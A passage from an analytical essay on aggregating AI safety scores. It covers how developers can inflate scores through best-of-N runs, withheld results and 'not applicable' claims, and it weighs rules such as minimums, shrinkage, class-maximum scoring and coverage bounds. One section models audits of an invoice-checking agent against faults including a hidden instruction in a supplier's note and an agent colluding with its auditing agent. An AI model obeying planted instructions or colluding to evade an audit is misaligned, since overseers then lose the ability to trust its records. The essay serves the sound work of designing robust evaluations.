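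Caps also make the total drop sharply at the threshold. An agent that scores 95 on everything else gets a total of 89.8 if it scores 30 on security, but only 30 if it scores 29.9. A developer just below the threshold can gain almost 60 points by raising the security score by a tenth of a point, which is a strong reason to rerun the test until the agent passes by luck. It therefore makes sense to use longer tests or several runs for the components that can trigger a cap, because they need more precise measurement than the rest. In *AgentAudit* the evaluator produces all ten components from the same record of the agent's actions, but a developer that supplies its own results could avoid the cap by leaving out the security test, unless a missing result triggers the cap too.

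In *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026) describe a similar method in finance. Their company, Minerva, scores stock-trading strategies from 0 to 100 by combining five statistical checks, and shows a score of 80 or more only if a strategy passes all five.

One of these checks corrects for best-of-N selection. A trader may try thousands of versions of a strategy on past prices and keep the one that would have earned the most, so the check tests whether that version did better than the best of the same number of worthless strategies would have done by luck. A safety scorer could in principle make the same correction. If A reports the best of ten runs on a 100-question test, the scorer can subtract the 6.2 points that luck adds on average, but only if the scorer knows there were ten runs. Minerva can count the versions tried because its own platform runs the search,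 whereas a safety scorer would usually have to rely on the developer's count.

Santoni and colleagues warn that their score is informative only about strategies that nobody selected for scoring well on it. A published safety score can hardly meet that condition. Good statistical checks also don't ensure that a score predicts anything. In a test on new market data, which Santoni and colleagues had planned in advance, their score had almost no correlation with later performance (0.013), possibly because few of the strategies had any real advantage to detect.

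### What the minimum costs

Using the lowest test result as the score seems appropriate if no amount of good behaviour should make up for one dangerous failure. Its main drawback is that the score tends to fall as a developer runs more tests, even when the model stays the same. If a model's results follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected minimum is 58.4 with five tests and 51.3 with twenty. The rule therefore penalises a developer by about 7 points, on average, for running twenty tests instead of five.

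A fixed list of tests solves most of this problem, because every developer then faces the same expected drop. Scores from two different lists still aren't comparable, and a scorer who extends the list should expect all scores to fall.

Measurement error lowers the minimum too. B's true result is 70 on every test, but if each measured result has a standard error of 4 points, the lowest of ten will average about 64. This makes an evenly good model appear to have a weak spot. Longer tests reduce the effect.

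The minimum also ignores everything except the worst result. A's other nine results could all fall to 14 without changing its score, and improving them won't raise the score until A improves the worst one. A scorer can reduce this problem by publishing the minimum and the mean as separate figures.

Even under the mean, a developer can lower its score by reporting a decent result. If A has reported its best five, adding the 70 lowers its average from 84.2 to 81.8. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a trust score for add-ons to AI agents, designed so that further positive evidence never lowers it. Such a rule removes the penalty for reporting another decent result, but it gives developers no reason to report a bad one.

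### How often each rule overstates

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, compared five aggregation rules on the related problem of how far one can rely on an audit of an AI agent. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales, which cover who controls the auditor, whether the auditor uses the same AI model and tools as the agent it is checking, and who could have altered the records. This gives 4³ = 64 possible configurations. The lowest is an agent that reviews itself from its own account of what it did.

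They had no data on how well real audits work, so they calculated "true" assurance from a model. It considers four things that can go wrong with an agent that checks invoices:

- a hidden instruction in a supplier's note suppresses a warning;
- a duplicate invoice arrives with altered payee details;
- an operator rewrites the log afterwards;
- the agent and an auditing agent secretly coordinate.

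For each kind of fault, the probability that the audit finds and reports something the agent missed is a product:

(probability that the auditor reports what it finds) × (probability that the auditor catches the fault) × (1 if the records are good enough to show the fault, otherwise 0)

Ghanem and Al-Bander set the first factor at 0 for self-review, 0.6 for an internal team, 0.9 for an outside firm paid by the company, and 1 for an auditor appointed by a third party such as a regulator. The second factor ranges from 9.9% for an auditor built on the same model as the agent to 85.9% for one that shares no AI components with it. For some faults, however, a mechanical check makes detection certain. The true assurance of a configuration is the lowest of the four probabilities, because an adversary would choose the fault the audit is least likely to find.

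They then put the rules' results and the true assurance on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted how often each rule's result was too high or too low.

| Rule | Overstated assurance | Understated assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.2% of configurations | 4.7% |
| Minimum | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product of the grades | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| 1 for top grades throughout, otherwise 0 | never | 35.9% |

The fifth rule, a weighted sum, overstated assurance in 90.6% of configurations. The median overstatement was 0.33 for the mean, a third of the scale, and zero for the minimum. For example, an auditor might be appointed by a regulator and built on unrelated technology, but have to rely on logs that the operator could rewrite. The grades are 3, 3 and 1 out of 3, so the mean gives 0.78 and the minimum gives 0.33. The true assurance is zero, because two of the four faults leave no trustworthy trace, so both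 scores are too high, but the minimum is much closer.

The comparison is partly circular. When assurance is a product of factors, a zero on any one of them makes the whole product zero, so any rule that lets strengths compensate for weaknesses will overstate assurance. The 92.2% figure shows how badly the mean can mislead if safety is only as strong as its weakest part, but it isn't evidence that safety works that way.

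However, the mean ranked the configurations about as well as the minimum and the product did. Its rank correlation with true assurance was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for the minimum and 0.71 for the product. The rules can still disagree about a particular pair. For example, grades of 3, 3 and 0 beat grades of 1, 1 and 1 under the mean but lose under the minimum. When Ghanem and Al-Bander gave self-review a 20% chance of reporting a fault, instead of no chance, the mean ranked the configurations better than the minimum did, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.58. In this model, then, the mean is a poor guide for a buyer who rejects everything below some threshold, but about as good as the minimum for one who only wants to rank the options. All 64 configurations had all three grades, so the study did not cover developers that leave one out.

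### Nominal and effective weights

A component's *nominal weight* is its weight in the formula. Its *effective weight* is its actual influence on the scores, which also depends on how much results on that component vary. Suppose a score gives half its weight to refusals and half to jailbreak resistance, and developers' results have a standard deviation of 2 points on refusals and 20 on jailbreak resistance. If the two are uncorrelated, refusals contribute (0.5 × 2)² = 1 to the variance of the score and jailbreak resistance contributes (0.5 × 20)² = 100. Jailbreak resistance, with a nominal weight of 50%, therefore accounts for about 99% of the variance.

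For any weighted sum S, the share of component i is

wᵢ Cov(sᵢ, S) / Var(S)

and these shares add up to 1. A scorer who has results for a dozen developers can calculate them in a spreadsheet, and should do so before defending any set of weights. A point for having a model card, which nearly every popular model has, would carry almost no effective weight. When the Cloud Security Alliance cut the weight of security in RiskRubric, the effect on the ranking depended on how much models differ on security.

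A cap can make a component's effective weight very different from its nominal weight. In *AgentAudit*, security has a nominal weight of 8%. If an agent scores 95 on everything else, a drop in its security score from 95 to 30 lowers the overall score by 5.2 points. A further drop of 0.1 points in security triggers the cap and lowers the overall score by almost 60 points.

If a scorer averages whatever results developers report, selective reporting also lets developers in effect choose their own weights. When a developer reports only five of its ten results, each of the five counts for 20% of its average instead of 10%, and the other five count for nothing.

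Some components can also add far more random error to a score than others. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) studies a score that combines a model's accuracy, explainability and robustness to disturbed inputs. For one model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, the standard errors were 0.0294 for accuracy, 0.00095 for explainability and 0.0069 for robustness. If all three measures had equal weight and their errors were uncorrelated, accuracy would account for about 95% of the score's random error and explainability for about 0.1%.

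A developer that picks its best runs gains most where the random error is largest. Picking the best of ten runs raises a component's score by an average of 1.54 standard errors, which adds 1.54 × weight × standard error to the total. Suppose two tests each carry half the weight, and a model has an 80% chance of passing any question. Picking the best of ten runs then adds 6.2 points to the total on a test with 25 questions and 1.5 points on one with 400.

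### Shrinking noisy results

One way to make noisy tests less attractive is to give less credit for a surprising result when the test was short. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. Let μ be the average true result among developers, σ the standard deviation of true results around it, and τ the standard error of the test. The scorer replaces the reported result x with

μ + σ²/(σ² + τ²) × (x − μ)

Suppose μ is 70, σ is 10 and a developer reports 90. On a 100-question test, τ is about 4 and the developer gets credit for 87.2. On a 25-question test, τ is about 8 and it gets credit for 82.2.

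In *Rewarding Noise*, Kessler (2026) studied how this changes people's behaviour at Amazon. Product teams there try out new features in A/B tests, which show a feature to only some customers. A fixed amount of traffic can go into a few precise tests or many noisy ones. If the company credits teams with the raw measured effect of each feature they launch, teams can do well by running many noisy tests and launching the features with the highest measured effects. In Kessler's model, shrinkage removes this reward for noise. If launching a feature has no side costs, shrinkage also fully aligns the team's interests with the company's.

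In 2024, one part of Amazon's business switched from nearly raw results to shrunken ones. Kessler compared five months before the switch with the same five months a year later. The number of tests fell by about 15%, their standard error fell by more than 30%, and the ratio of real effects to noise more than doubled. Teams launched less than half as many features, but he estimates that the total value of testing rose by about 60%. Amazon changed its criteria for launching features at the same time, so we can't tell from the data how much of this was due to shrinkage. In another part of the business that kept using raw results, the number of tests rose and their precision hardly changed, which makes a company-wide trend a less likely explanation.

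A safety scorer can't simply copy this. In Amazon's case, a team loses nothing from a bad result because the feature doesn't launch. In a safety score, a bad result counts, and shrinkage pulls it up towards the average. A's 14 would become 21.7 on a 100-question test and 35.9 on a 25-question test, so a developer that expects to do badly would now prefer the shorter test. The scorer can prevent this by setting a minimum number of questions.

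Shrinkage also assumes that the reported result comes from one ordinary run. If a developer secretly reports the best of ten runs, shrinkage reduces the developer's average gain from 6.2 points to 5.3 on the 100-question test and from 12.3 to 7.5 on the 25-question test. Shrinkage also does very little to correct for missing results. If A reports only its best five results from 100-question tests, its shrunken average is 82.2, still well ahead of B.

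### Scoring every variant at its worst

Developers can also choose between versions of a test that ought to count as the same, such as the five settings of one refusal test that gave results between 79 and 91. Burnat and Davidson (2026) worked out a rule against this in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*. They developed it for online platforms that recommend content, and for regulators who want to know how much of that content is harmful.

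In their model, an automatic detector gives each item a harm score between 0 and 1. The platform's score M is the average harm score of everything it shows, and the platform passes if M is no higher than a set limit. The same harmful item may exist in several *equivalent variants*, for example with a different caption or wording. The auditor decides which variants count as equivalent and publishes the resulting classes before the platform chooses what to show. One of their examples is a class of four sentences that express hatred of women using different verbs.

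If the detector scores two equally harmful variants of an item differently, the platform can improve M without reducing harm. If the platform switches from showing only the first variant to showing only the second, M changes from the first variant's score to the second's, but the content users see is just as harmful.

Burnat and Davidson therefore give every variant the highest score that any variant in its class received, so swapping one for another has no effect. Using the class average would also achieve this, but it would give an obviously harmful variant a lower score than the detector did. They prove that the class maximum produces the lowest scores of any rule that treats equivalent variants alike and never goes below the detector's own scores. Any such rule must give every variant in a class at least the highest score the detector gave in that class.

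The rule also allows the auditor to put an upper limit on the actual harm:

H* ≤ M/α + η

H* is the share of the platform's recommendations that are truly harmful, and M is now the score under the class-maximum rule. To find α, the auditor takes the highest detector score in each harmful class and then picks the lowest of these. η is an upper limit on the share of recommendations that the auditor has misclassified as harmful or harmless.

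The bound holds because every recommendation from a harmful class adds at least α to the sum used to compute M, so the share of recommendations from such classes can't exceed M/α. Items that may be harmful although the auditor labelled their class harmless add at most η to the harmful share. In one worked example α is 0.85, so if M is 0.20 and there are no labelling errors, at most 23.5% of recommendations are harmful. With the detector's raw scores, the auditor would have to divide M by the lowest score of any harmful variant, which is 0.10. The limit would then be 200%, which is useless because a share can't exceed 100% anyway.

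The bound holds whatever the platform chooses to show, but it is only useful if α is high and η is low. If the detector misses every variant in some class, scoring each at 0.05 or less, the limit at M = 0.20 becomes 400%. Burnat and Davidson advise auditors to report such a class separately as uncertified. An average error rate cannot replace η, because a platform could concentrate its recommendations on the few items the auditor got wrong. Burnat and Davidson want auditors to check every variant, or at least to have an error bound that applies to each one.

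To see how large the effect could be, they generated 500 artificial catalogues, each with five harmless and five harmful classes. Every harmful class had one variant that the detector caught and one that it mostly missed. The platform chose whatever earned it the most while keeping its score at or below 0.20.

| Scoring rule | Mean share of harmful recommendations | Mean value to the platform |
|---|---|---|
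| Each variant at its own score | 1.00 | 0.887 |
| Class average | 0.266 | 0.712 |
| Class maximum | 0.116 | 0.684 |

With raw scores, the platform passed the audit while recommending only harmful content. That result follows directly from the set-up, in which every harmful item had a variant that escaped the detector and earned the platform slightly more. The set-up also helped the class-maximum rule, because the detector caught at least one variant in every harmful class, so α never fell below 0.75. The simulation, which used no real platform or detector, shows what a purely self-interested platform could do under these conditions, but not how often platforms do it.

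The theory also takes the auditor's classes as given. It doesn't cover platforms that invent variants outside the published list or lobby over what counts as equivalent. If a class mixes harmful and harmless items, the resulting error has to be included in η.

With those reservations, the idea also applies to AI tests. A scorer could treat the five settings of the refusal test as one class and use the worst result, 79, so that a developer would gain nothing by choosing among them. But the scorer needs all five results, because if the developer runs the tests and reports only the 91, the worst reported result is 91. The rule works for Burnat and Davidson because the auditor scores every variant in the class, including those that the platform never shows. A safety scorer would have to run the test in every setting itself or require developers to report results for a fixed list of settings.

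The list of variants should also be the same for every developer. Taking the worst of several noisy results has the same drawback as taking the minimum, and a developer with more variants on its list would tend to score lower.

### What a confidence interval covers

Sokolov and colleagues propose reporting compliance scores with confidence intervals, which they calculate using a method called the bootstrap. The scorer draws a random sample from the test cases, with some cases appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the whole score from it. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. Their robustness measure depends on randomly disturbing the inputs, so they can also redraw these disturbances each time.

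Recalculating the whole score matters because components measured on the same test cases tend to have correlated errors. In one example with two linked models, treating their errors as independent made the interval 23.6% too narrow. In other cases, it made the interval slightly too wide.

A system passes if its whole interval lies above the threshold, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and is otherwise "undecided". One simulated system scored 0.808, with an interval from 0.768 to 0.847. It would pass at a threshold of 0.75 but be undecided at 0.80, even though its score is above 0.80. This rule improves on comparing the score alone with the threshold, and it gives developers a reason to run longer tests.

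The method is less reliable for the minimum. When two components are nearly tied for lowest, a small change in the data can switch which one sets the score, and the usual ways of calculating an interval may fail. In such a case, Sokolov and colleagues found that two standard methods gave intervals whose widths differed by about a quarter, and neither was guaranteed to be right. They recommend looking at each component's interval instead.

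All of these intervals estimate how much the score might have changed if the same procedure had used other test cases of the same kind. Resampling can't recover results that the developer left out, because they are not in the data. Suppose each of A's results has a standard error of 4 points. The average of its best five is 84.2, with a 95% interval from 80.7 to 87.7. The interval for B's average of ten results runs from 67.5 to 72.5. These intervals are far apart, so a reader would be very confident that A is safer than B. If A instead reports all ten tests but picks the best of ten runs for each, its average is 70.2 and the interval calculated in the usual way runs from 67.7 to 72.7, which still excludes its true average of 64.

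A more cautious scorer might treat the tests as a sample of all the tests one could run, and base the interval on how much A's results vary. This gives A an interval of 45 to 83 with all ten results, and 78 to 91 with only the best five. Leaving out the bad results raises the interval and cuts its width by about two thirds.

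## Deciding what a missing result counts for

A scorer who averages only the reported results is counting each missing result as equal to that average, perhaps without having chosen to. Other rules give a missing result a different value. Whatever the value, a developer gains by withholding any result that would score below it.

The table applies four rules to Developer A, whose ten results average 64 and whose best five average 84.2. It adds Developer C, which would score 70 on every test but can afford to run only five.

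| Missing-result rule | A reports all ten | A reports its best five | C reports the five it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the gap | 64 | 84.2 | 70 |
| Count it as zero | 64 | 42.1 | 35 |
| Fill in a default value of 50 | 64 | 67.1 | 60 |
| Publish coverage and bounds | 64 (coverage 100%) | 42.1 to 92.1 (coverage 50%) | 35 to 85 (coverage 50%) |

If the scorer averages only the reported results, each missing result in effect counts as that average, which rises as A withholds its lower results. A's full average is 64, so A gains by dropping the four results below that. The remaining six average 81.8, so dropping the 80, 78 and 70 would raise the average further. Only the scorer's minimum of five results stops A from reporting just its 90.

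If a missing result counts as zero, A does best by reporting everything, because leaving out even the 14 would lower its score from 64 to 62.6. The drawback is that C gets 35 because it ran out of money, even though it hid nothing and its model is better than A's.

A default value is a compromise between these two rules. With a default of 50, C gets 60, which is closer to its true 70. But A can now raise its score to 70.1 by withholding its 45, 30 and 14, and so overtake Developer B, which reported 70 on every test. Using the industry average as the default gives every developer a reason to withhold its result on any component where it is below average.

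"Zero" in these rules has to mean the worst result for safety, which isn't always the lowest number on the test. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports scores on a three-test index of hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and 37% on two of the tests and 0% on the third, with a note that it had declined some tasks. Its index score was 33, the mean of the three, but the first two alone average 50. Counting declined tasks as failures makes sense if the index is meant to measure what a user can get out of the model. But if a safety scorer used the same figures to judge how dangerous the model is, each declined task would make it look safer, just as weak elicitation does. So on a test of dangerous capabilities, the cautious value for a missing result is the highest score.

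### What bounds leave to the reader

The bounds in the last row are the scores A would get if it had scored 0 or 100 on every missing test. If L is the weighted sum of the reported results and C is the coverage, they run from

L to L + 100(1 − C)

For A's best five, L is 42.1 and C is 0.5. If the reported results are accurate, the bounds contain A's true average whatever the missing results are, but they are wide. Even if A withholds only the 14, its bounds are 62.6 to 72.6, and a reader still can't tell whether A is safer than B.

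Readers who have to choose a model will still apply some rule for missing results to the bounds. Using the lower bound counts gaps as zero, using the midpoint, 67.1, fills them in with 50, and using only the 84.2 ignores them. Publishing bounds therefore leaves the decision to readers, and how well that works depends on how they interpret a missing result.

### Why silence ought to be bad news

In 1981, the economists Grossman and Milgrom each argued that sensible buyers would force sellers to reveal everything, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. To apply the argument to safety tests, suppose each developer has one result, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. It can publish the result or keep quiet, but it can't lie.

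1. If nobody published, buyers would assume that every developer was average, at 50. Every developer with more than 50 would then do better by publishing.
2. Once those developers have published, the silent ones have results between 0 and 50, and buyers who understand this assume 25. Every developer with more than 25 now publishes.
3. The silent ones are then between 0 and 25, so buyers assume 12.5, and the next group publishes.

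This continues until every developer with a result above 0 has something to gain from publishing. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked for safety scores, scorers wouldn't need a rule for missing results, because readers would treat each gap as close to the worst possible result and developers would fill the gaps themselves.

The argument assumes that publishing costs nothing and that buyers know the result exists, can trust it once published, notice when it is missing, and are suspicious enough of silence. It fails when an aggregate score is published without its coverage, because buyers can't see that anything is missing.

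### When the result may not exist

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the assumption that buyers know the result exists. A developer without a result has to stay silent, so a developer with a bad result can also stay silent without buyers being able to tell the two apart.

Suppose quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and each developer has a result with probability p. Developers with results below some threshold t keep quiet. The silent group then consists of a share 1 − p with no result, whose average quality is 1/2, and a share pt with a bad result, whose average quality is t/2. Buyers who know all this will value a silent developer at

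[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so this value has to equal t. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Share of developers with a result (p) | Results hidden below (t) | Share of developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
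|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 95% | 0.18 | 22% | 78% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When p is 0.8, 20% of developers have no result, but 45% stay silent. Even when 99% of developers have a result, the worst 9% of results stay hidden. Buyers in this model value silence correctly on average, but they are wrong about almost every silent developer, because at p = 0.8 those hiding a result average about 0.15 and those without one average 0.5.

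A scorer could use the formula to choose a default value for each component. A company always knows whether it has a whistleblowing policy, so p is close to 1 and a missing answer should get close to the worst mark. A controlled trial of whether a model helps novices build a weapon is expensive, and many developers won't have run one. If half of them have, the default is 41 on a scale from 0 to 100. These figures assume that every quality level is equally likely. Unless the scorer can find out which tests a developer ran, it also has to estimate p, which developers have an incentive to make look low.

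Counting a missing result as t is fair on average, but it leaves every result below t hidden. Developers will publish all their results only if a missing one counts as the worst possible result, and that rule is hard on developers like C. A scorer therefore has to choose between learning about the worst results and being fair to developers that have none. For tests of catastrophic risks, it seems better to accept some unfairness, perhaps while helping poorer developers pay for the tests.

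### When publishing or testing is costly

A publishing cost also stops the unravelling. Suppose every developer has a result, but publishing it costs the equivalent of c on the quality scale. If developers hide results below t, buyers value a missing result at t/2. A developer with result t is indifferent between publishing and hiding it when t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. If c is 0.1, developers hide all results below 0.2.

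In AI safety, publishing results can be risky because details about a dangerous capability or a security measure may help an attacker. A scorer who lets developers submit results confidentially reduces this risk and can then penalize missing results more heavily.

Dye's p is also partly the developer's choice, because a developer can decide not to run a test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that a disclosure law can therefore discourage testing. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and is hiding a bad result. A seller that hasn't tested can't prove it, so it tests and publishes the result. If the law requires sellers to publish every test they run, buyers can infer that a silent seller didn't test. They no longer have a reason to assume the worst, so a seller can avoid publishing bad results by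 not testing.

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) considers sellers whose costs of learning about their product differ and are unknown to buyers, so a seller that discloses nothing may never have looked. A seller that is allowed to withhold bad news has more reason to look than one that must disclose whatever it finds.

The same thing can happen with a score. Suppose a developer's result on a new test is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a missing result counts as 50. If the developer may hide a bad result, running the test gives it 62.5 on average, because it reports any result above 50 and otherwise takes the 50. If it must report every test it runs, it can expect 50, the same as without testing, so it would rather not pay for the test. If a missing result counts as 0, running the test gains it 50 points on average under either reporting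 rule. A scorer who requires developers to report every test they run therefore needs to give missing results a low value, or the requirement will discourage testing. That would be especially harmful for safety tests, because developers also use them to find what they need to fix.

### Whether people distrust silence enough

All these models assume that readers work out what silence implies. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in the laboratory with a two-player game. The sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more the closer the guess is, while the sender earns more the higher the guess is.

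Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. If unravelling had worked perfectly, they would have revealed every number from 2 upwards, and receivers would have taken silence to mean 1. How much each sender withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about the withheld numbers.

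Suppose senders withhold every 1 and every 2, so that the hidden numbers average 1.5. A receiver who guesses 2.5 whenever a number is withheld will be one point too high on average. A sender with a 2 gains half a point by withholding it, so withholding is a sensible response to gullible receivers.

We can't infer from a laboratory game how suspicious a security team would be when approving an AI model. Professional buyers have more at stake and more time than the players did. But they see few scores and seldom learn what a missing result would have been, so they don't get the feedback that made a difference in the experiment. The players could also see that the sender had withheld the number, which made their task easier in that respect. A scorer shouldn't rely on readers to discount the 84.2 themselves. The published figure should already be low if results are missing.

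### No evidence, no points

The strictest rule, which counts missing evidence as a zero, is already used to score AI companies on their promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous behaviour and protect model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to 31 December 2024. A company got a 1 if its own publications showed that it met the indicator, and a 0 if they didn't or if the researchers found nothing relevant. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. The average was about 53%.

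Wang and colleagues deliberately left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They argue that this makes the comparison fairer, because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. But a low score could then mean either that a company broke a promise or that it kept the promise without publicizing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and that only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly.

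A company can lose a point by leaving out one detail. Salesforce claimed credit for a *bug bounty* programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems, so the researchers gave it a 0 on that indicator. If the programme did cover them, one more sentence would have raised Salesforce's score by 3.3 points. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, so in many cases it was also unclear whether the evidence was missing.

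The rule is easiest to dispute for the protection of model weights, where a company might reasonably keep its methods secret. But for each of the three indicators on that subject, the researchers found at least one company that had published enough to satisfy it. They conclude that others could probably say more without weakening their security. A scorer who is thinking of excusing a gap can check whether a similar company has published the evidence, since that would make secrecy a weak reason to excuse it.

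### Scores with coverage and bounds

The most complete published example of the fourth rule comes from online shopping. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) rates shops' websites on whether an AI agent can enter them, find the full terms of a purchase and keep evidence of what it agreed to. Each test ends in a pass, a fail or "unknown". When a required term is missing, the result is a fail if the agent could read the page and unknown if it couldn't. A shop that blocks the agent therefore fails the access tests, while the tests of its pages' content remain unknown.

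They publish every score with its coverage and with bounds calculated as above. In their pilot, for example, two shops' websites both scored 50.0 on the tests that could be decided. The first had 15% coverage, because a barrier against bots hid its offers and policies, so its bounds ran from 7.5 to 92.5. The second had 90% coverage and bounds of 45 to 55.

A shop gets no rank if its coverage is below 90% overall or below 80% in any of the five areas tested. Only 115 of 330 shops met this standard with at least one of the two automated visitors used. When an area has few tests, one unknown result can be enough to put it below the minimum. One hotel resort had 95% coverage overall but got no rank, because one of the four tests in an area had an unknown result, which left that area at 75%.

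The scorer itself caused some of the gaps. Outside the access tests, 62% of the unknown results concerned pages that the visitor couldn't read. In another 16% the scanner had found no suitable page, and in 22% it had read the page but its rules didn't produce a result. It would be unfair to count these last two groups as zero without checking them by hand. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues also found six tests that could end only in a pass or an unknown, never in a fail. These carried 13.1% of the weight and raised the average score of the ranked shops from 87.7 to 89.0 for one of the visitors. A safety score can easily acquire a component that can only raise it, for example if the scorer gives credit for a good incident report but treats the absence of one as unknown.

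The pilot doesn't show that the scores predict anything about purchases, and the company behind it has a commercial interest in assessing shops. The bounds also account for missing results but not for wrong ones. When an AI model re-marked 192 of the verdicts on purchase terms, it agreed with the original rules on 62% of them. The sample wasn't representative of all the verdicts, but a shop with bounds of 86.0 to 89.6, the median among ranked shops for that visitor, may be measured less precisely than it looks.

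A coverage threshold limits selective reporting but doesn't end it. If A needs 90% coverage to be ranked, it can still drop its score of 14 and average 69.6. With a threshold of 80%, it can also drop its score of 30 and average 74.5, which puts it ahead of B. The scorer can remove this gain by ranking developers on their lower bounds, because A's lower bound is highest when it reports everything. The threshold then only keeps very incomplete results out of the ranking.

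If the scorer doesn't rank developers with missing results, a developer that expects to come last may prefer to leave results out, especially if readers take "incomplete assessment" to mean that the scorer hasn't finished its work. The scorer should list unranked developers on the same page as ranked ones, with their coverage, their lower bounds and the reasons for the gaps. A buyer who requires a minimum score should treat an unranked developer as failing to meet it.

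### Mistral and the unanswered survey

The French developer Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index and hadn't answered the institute's survey. According to *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, an AFP story published by Boursorama, Mistral objected that the index was designed for closed models. Many of Mistral's models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. Mistral argued that the companies using such models decide how to calibrate and deploy them and can build the safety controls their situation requires, and that the ranking penalises this approach. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that Mistral hadn't even answered the survey. NDTV quotes him as saying, "We reached out many, many times".

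Neither publishing open-weight models nor leaving the survey unanswered explains why Mistral came last, since DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did both and scored higher. The objection may explain part of the gap between Mistral and the leaders, which mostly sell closed models. But many of the index's criteria, such as a published safety framework or protection for whistleblowers, apply to any developer.

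Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators on information sharing. If reviewers weighted those indicators equally, not answering could lower a company's overall score by at most about 0.07 points, out of a possible 4.3. The indirect effect could be larger, because the survey covers things that companies often don't publish. There is no fixed rule for how to treat this missing information, so each reviewer decides.

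The argument for penalising silence is strong for a survey like this one. Sixteen of the 35 questions concern whistleblowing policies, and a company can answer those without running any tests, so in Dye's terms p is almost 1. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered and still got an F for governance, where the institute found no clear whistleblowing channel. If admitting that it has no policy earns a company the same F as saying nothing, it has no reason to admit it, but a small reward for answering can provide one.

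However, a company's willingness to fill in a non-profit's questionnaire doesn't measure its safety, and companies that respond may give false answers. If several organisations send out long surveys, a small developer may not have the staff to answer them all. Penalising non-response also gives each scorer power over companies that never agreed to take part. A separate indicator for non-response can penalise a company twice, because the missing answers can also lower its scores on other indicators.

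The results don't show how much not answering the survey lowered any company's score. Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud didn't and scored 0.87. xAI didn't answer this time and fell from fourth to seventh place, but the reviewers had other complaints, including no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The response rate hasn't improved. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported answers from five of eight companies for the previous edition, compared with five of nine in 2026. A reasonable compromise is to keep the penalty for not answering about as small as it is now, publish the unanswered questions, and give the worst mark only when a company withholds facts it must already know.

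### Controlling "not applicable"

Mistral's complaint raises the further possibility that some components don't apply to a developer. A scorer has to allow for this, but the exemption is the easiest way around a strict rule on missing results. If A could declare its five weakest tests not applicable, and the scorer removed them from the list, A would score 84.2 again. Its coverage would be 100%, so the score would look better supported than if A had left the results out.

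In the White House study, "not applicable" sometimes counted as a pass. The watermarking commitment covers audio and visual content, and companies that make no audio or visual models got full marks for it. The average score for watermarking was 92.2%, the highest of the eight commitments. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average was about 84%.

The effect on a single company can be large. Suppose a company makes only text models and satisfies 9 of the 26 indicators that don't concern watermarking. It scores 43% (13 of 30) if the four watermarking indicators count as passes, 35% (9 of 26) if the scorer removes them, and 30% (9 of 30) if they count as zero. Removing them is the most defensible option, because the company has neither kept nor broken a promise about watermarks.

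Wang and colleagues weren't consistent about this. They gave several companies zeros for protecting model weights, although they question whether that commitment suits companies that largely don't develop models. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets 0% on this commitment in the text but 100% in the tables. This discrepancy accounts for the two averages given for the commitment, 17% and 22.9%, and changes Palantir's total by ten points. One version may have treated the commitment as not applicable, but the paper contains no explanation.

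A scorer can avoid such problems by writing down the exemptions before collecting any evidence. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues fix the list of applicable tests in advance and remove a test only under a published rule that covers the whole type of business. The rule has a version number so that readers can see when it changed. For AI models, each exemption should depend on a fact that outsiders can check, such as whether the model produces audio, and should apply to every developer for which that fact is true. A developer may claim an exemption, but the scorer should decide, and the component should count as missing until the scorer accepts the claim. The published score should also show how much of the original weight the exemptions removed, because two developers scored on different lists are harder to compare.

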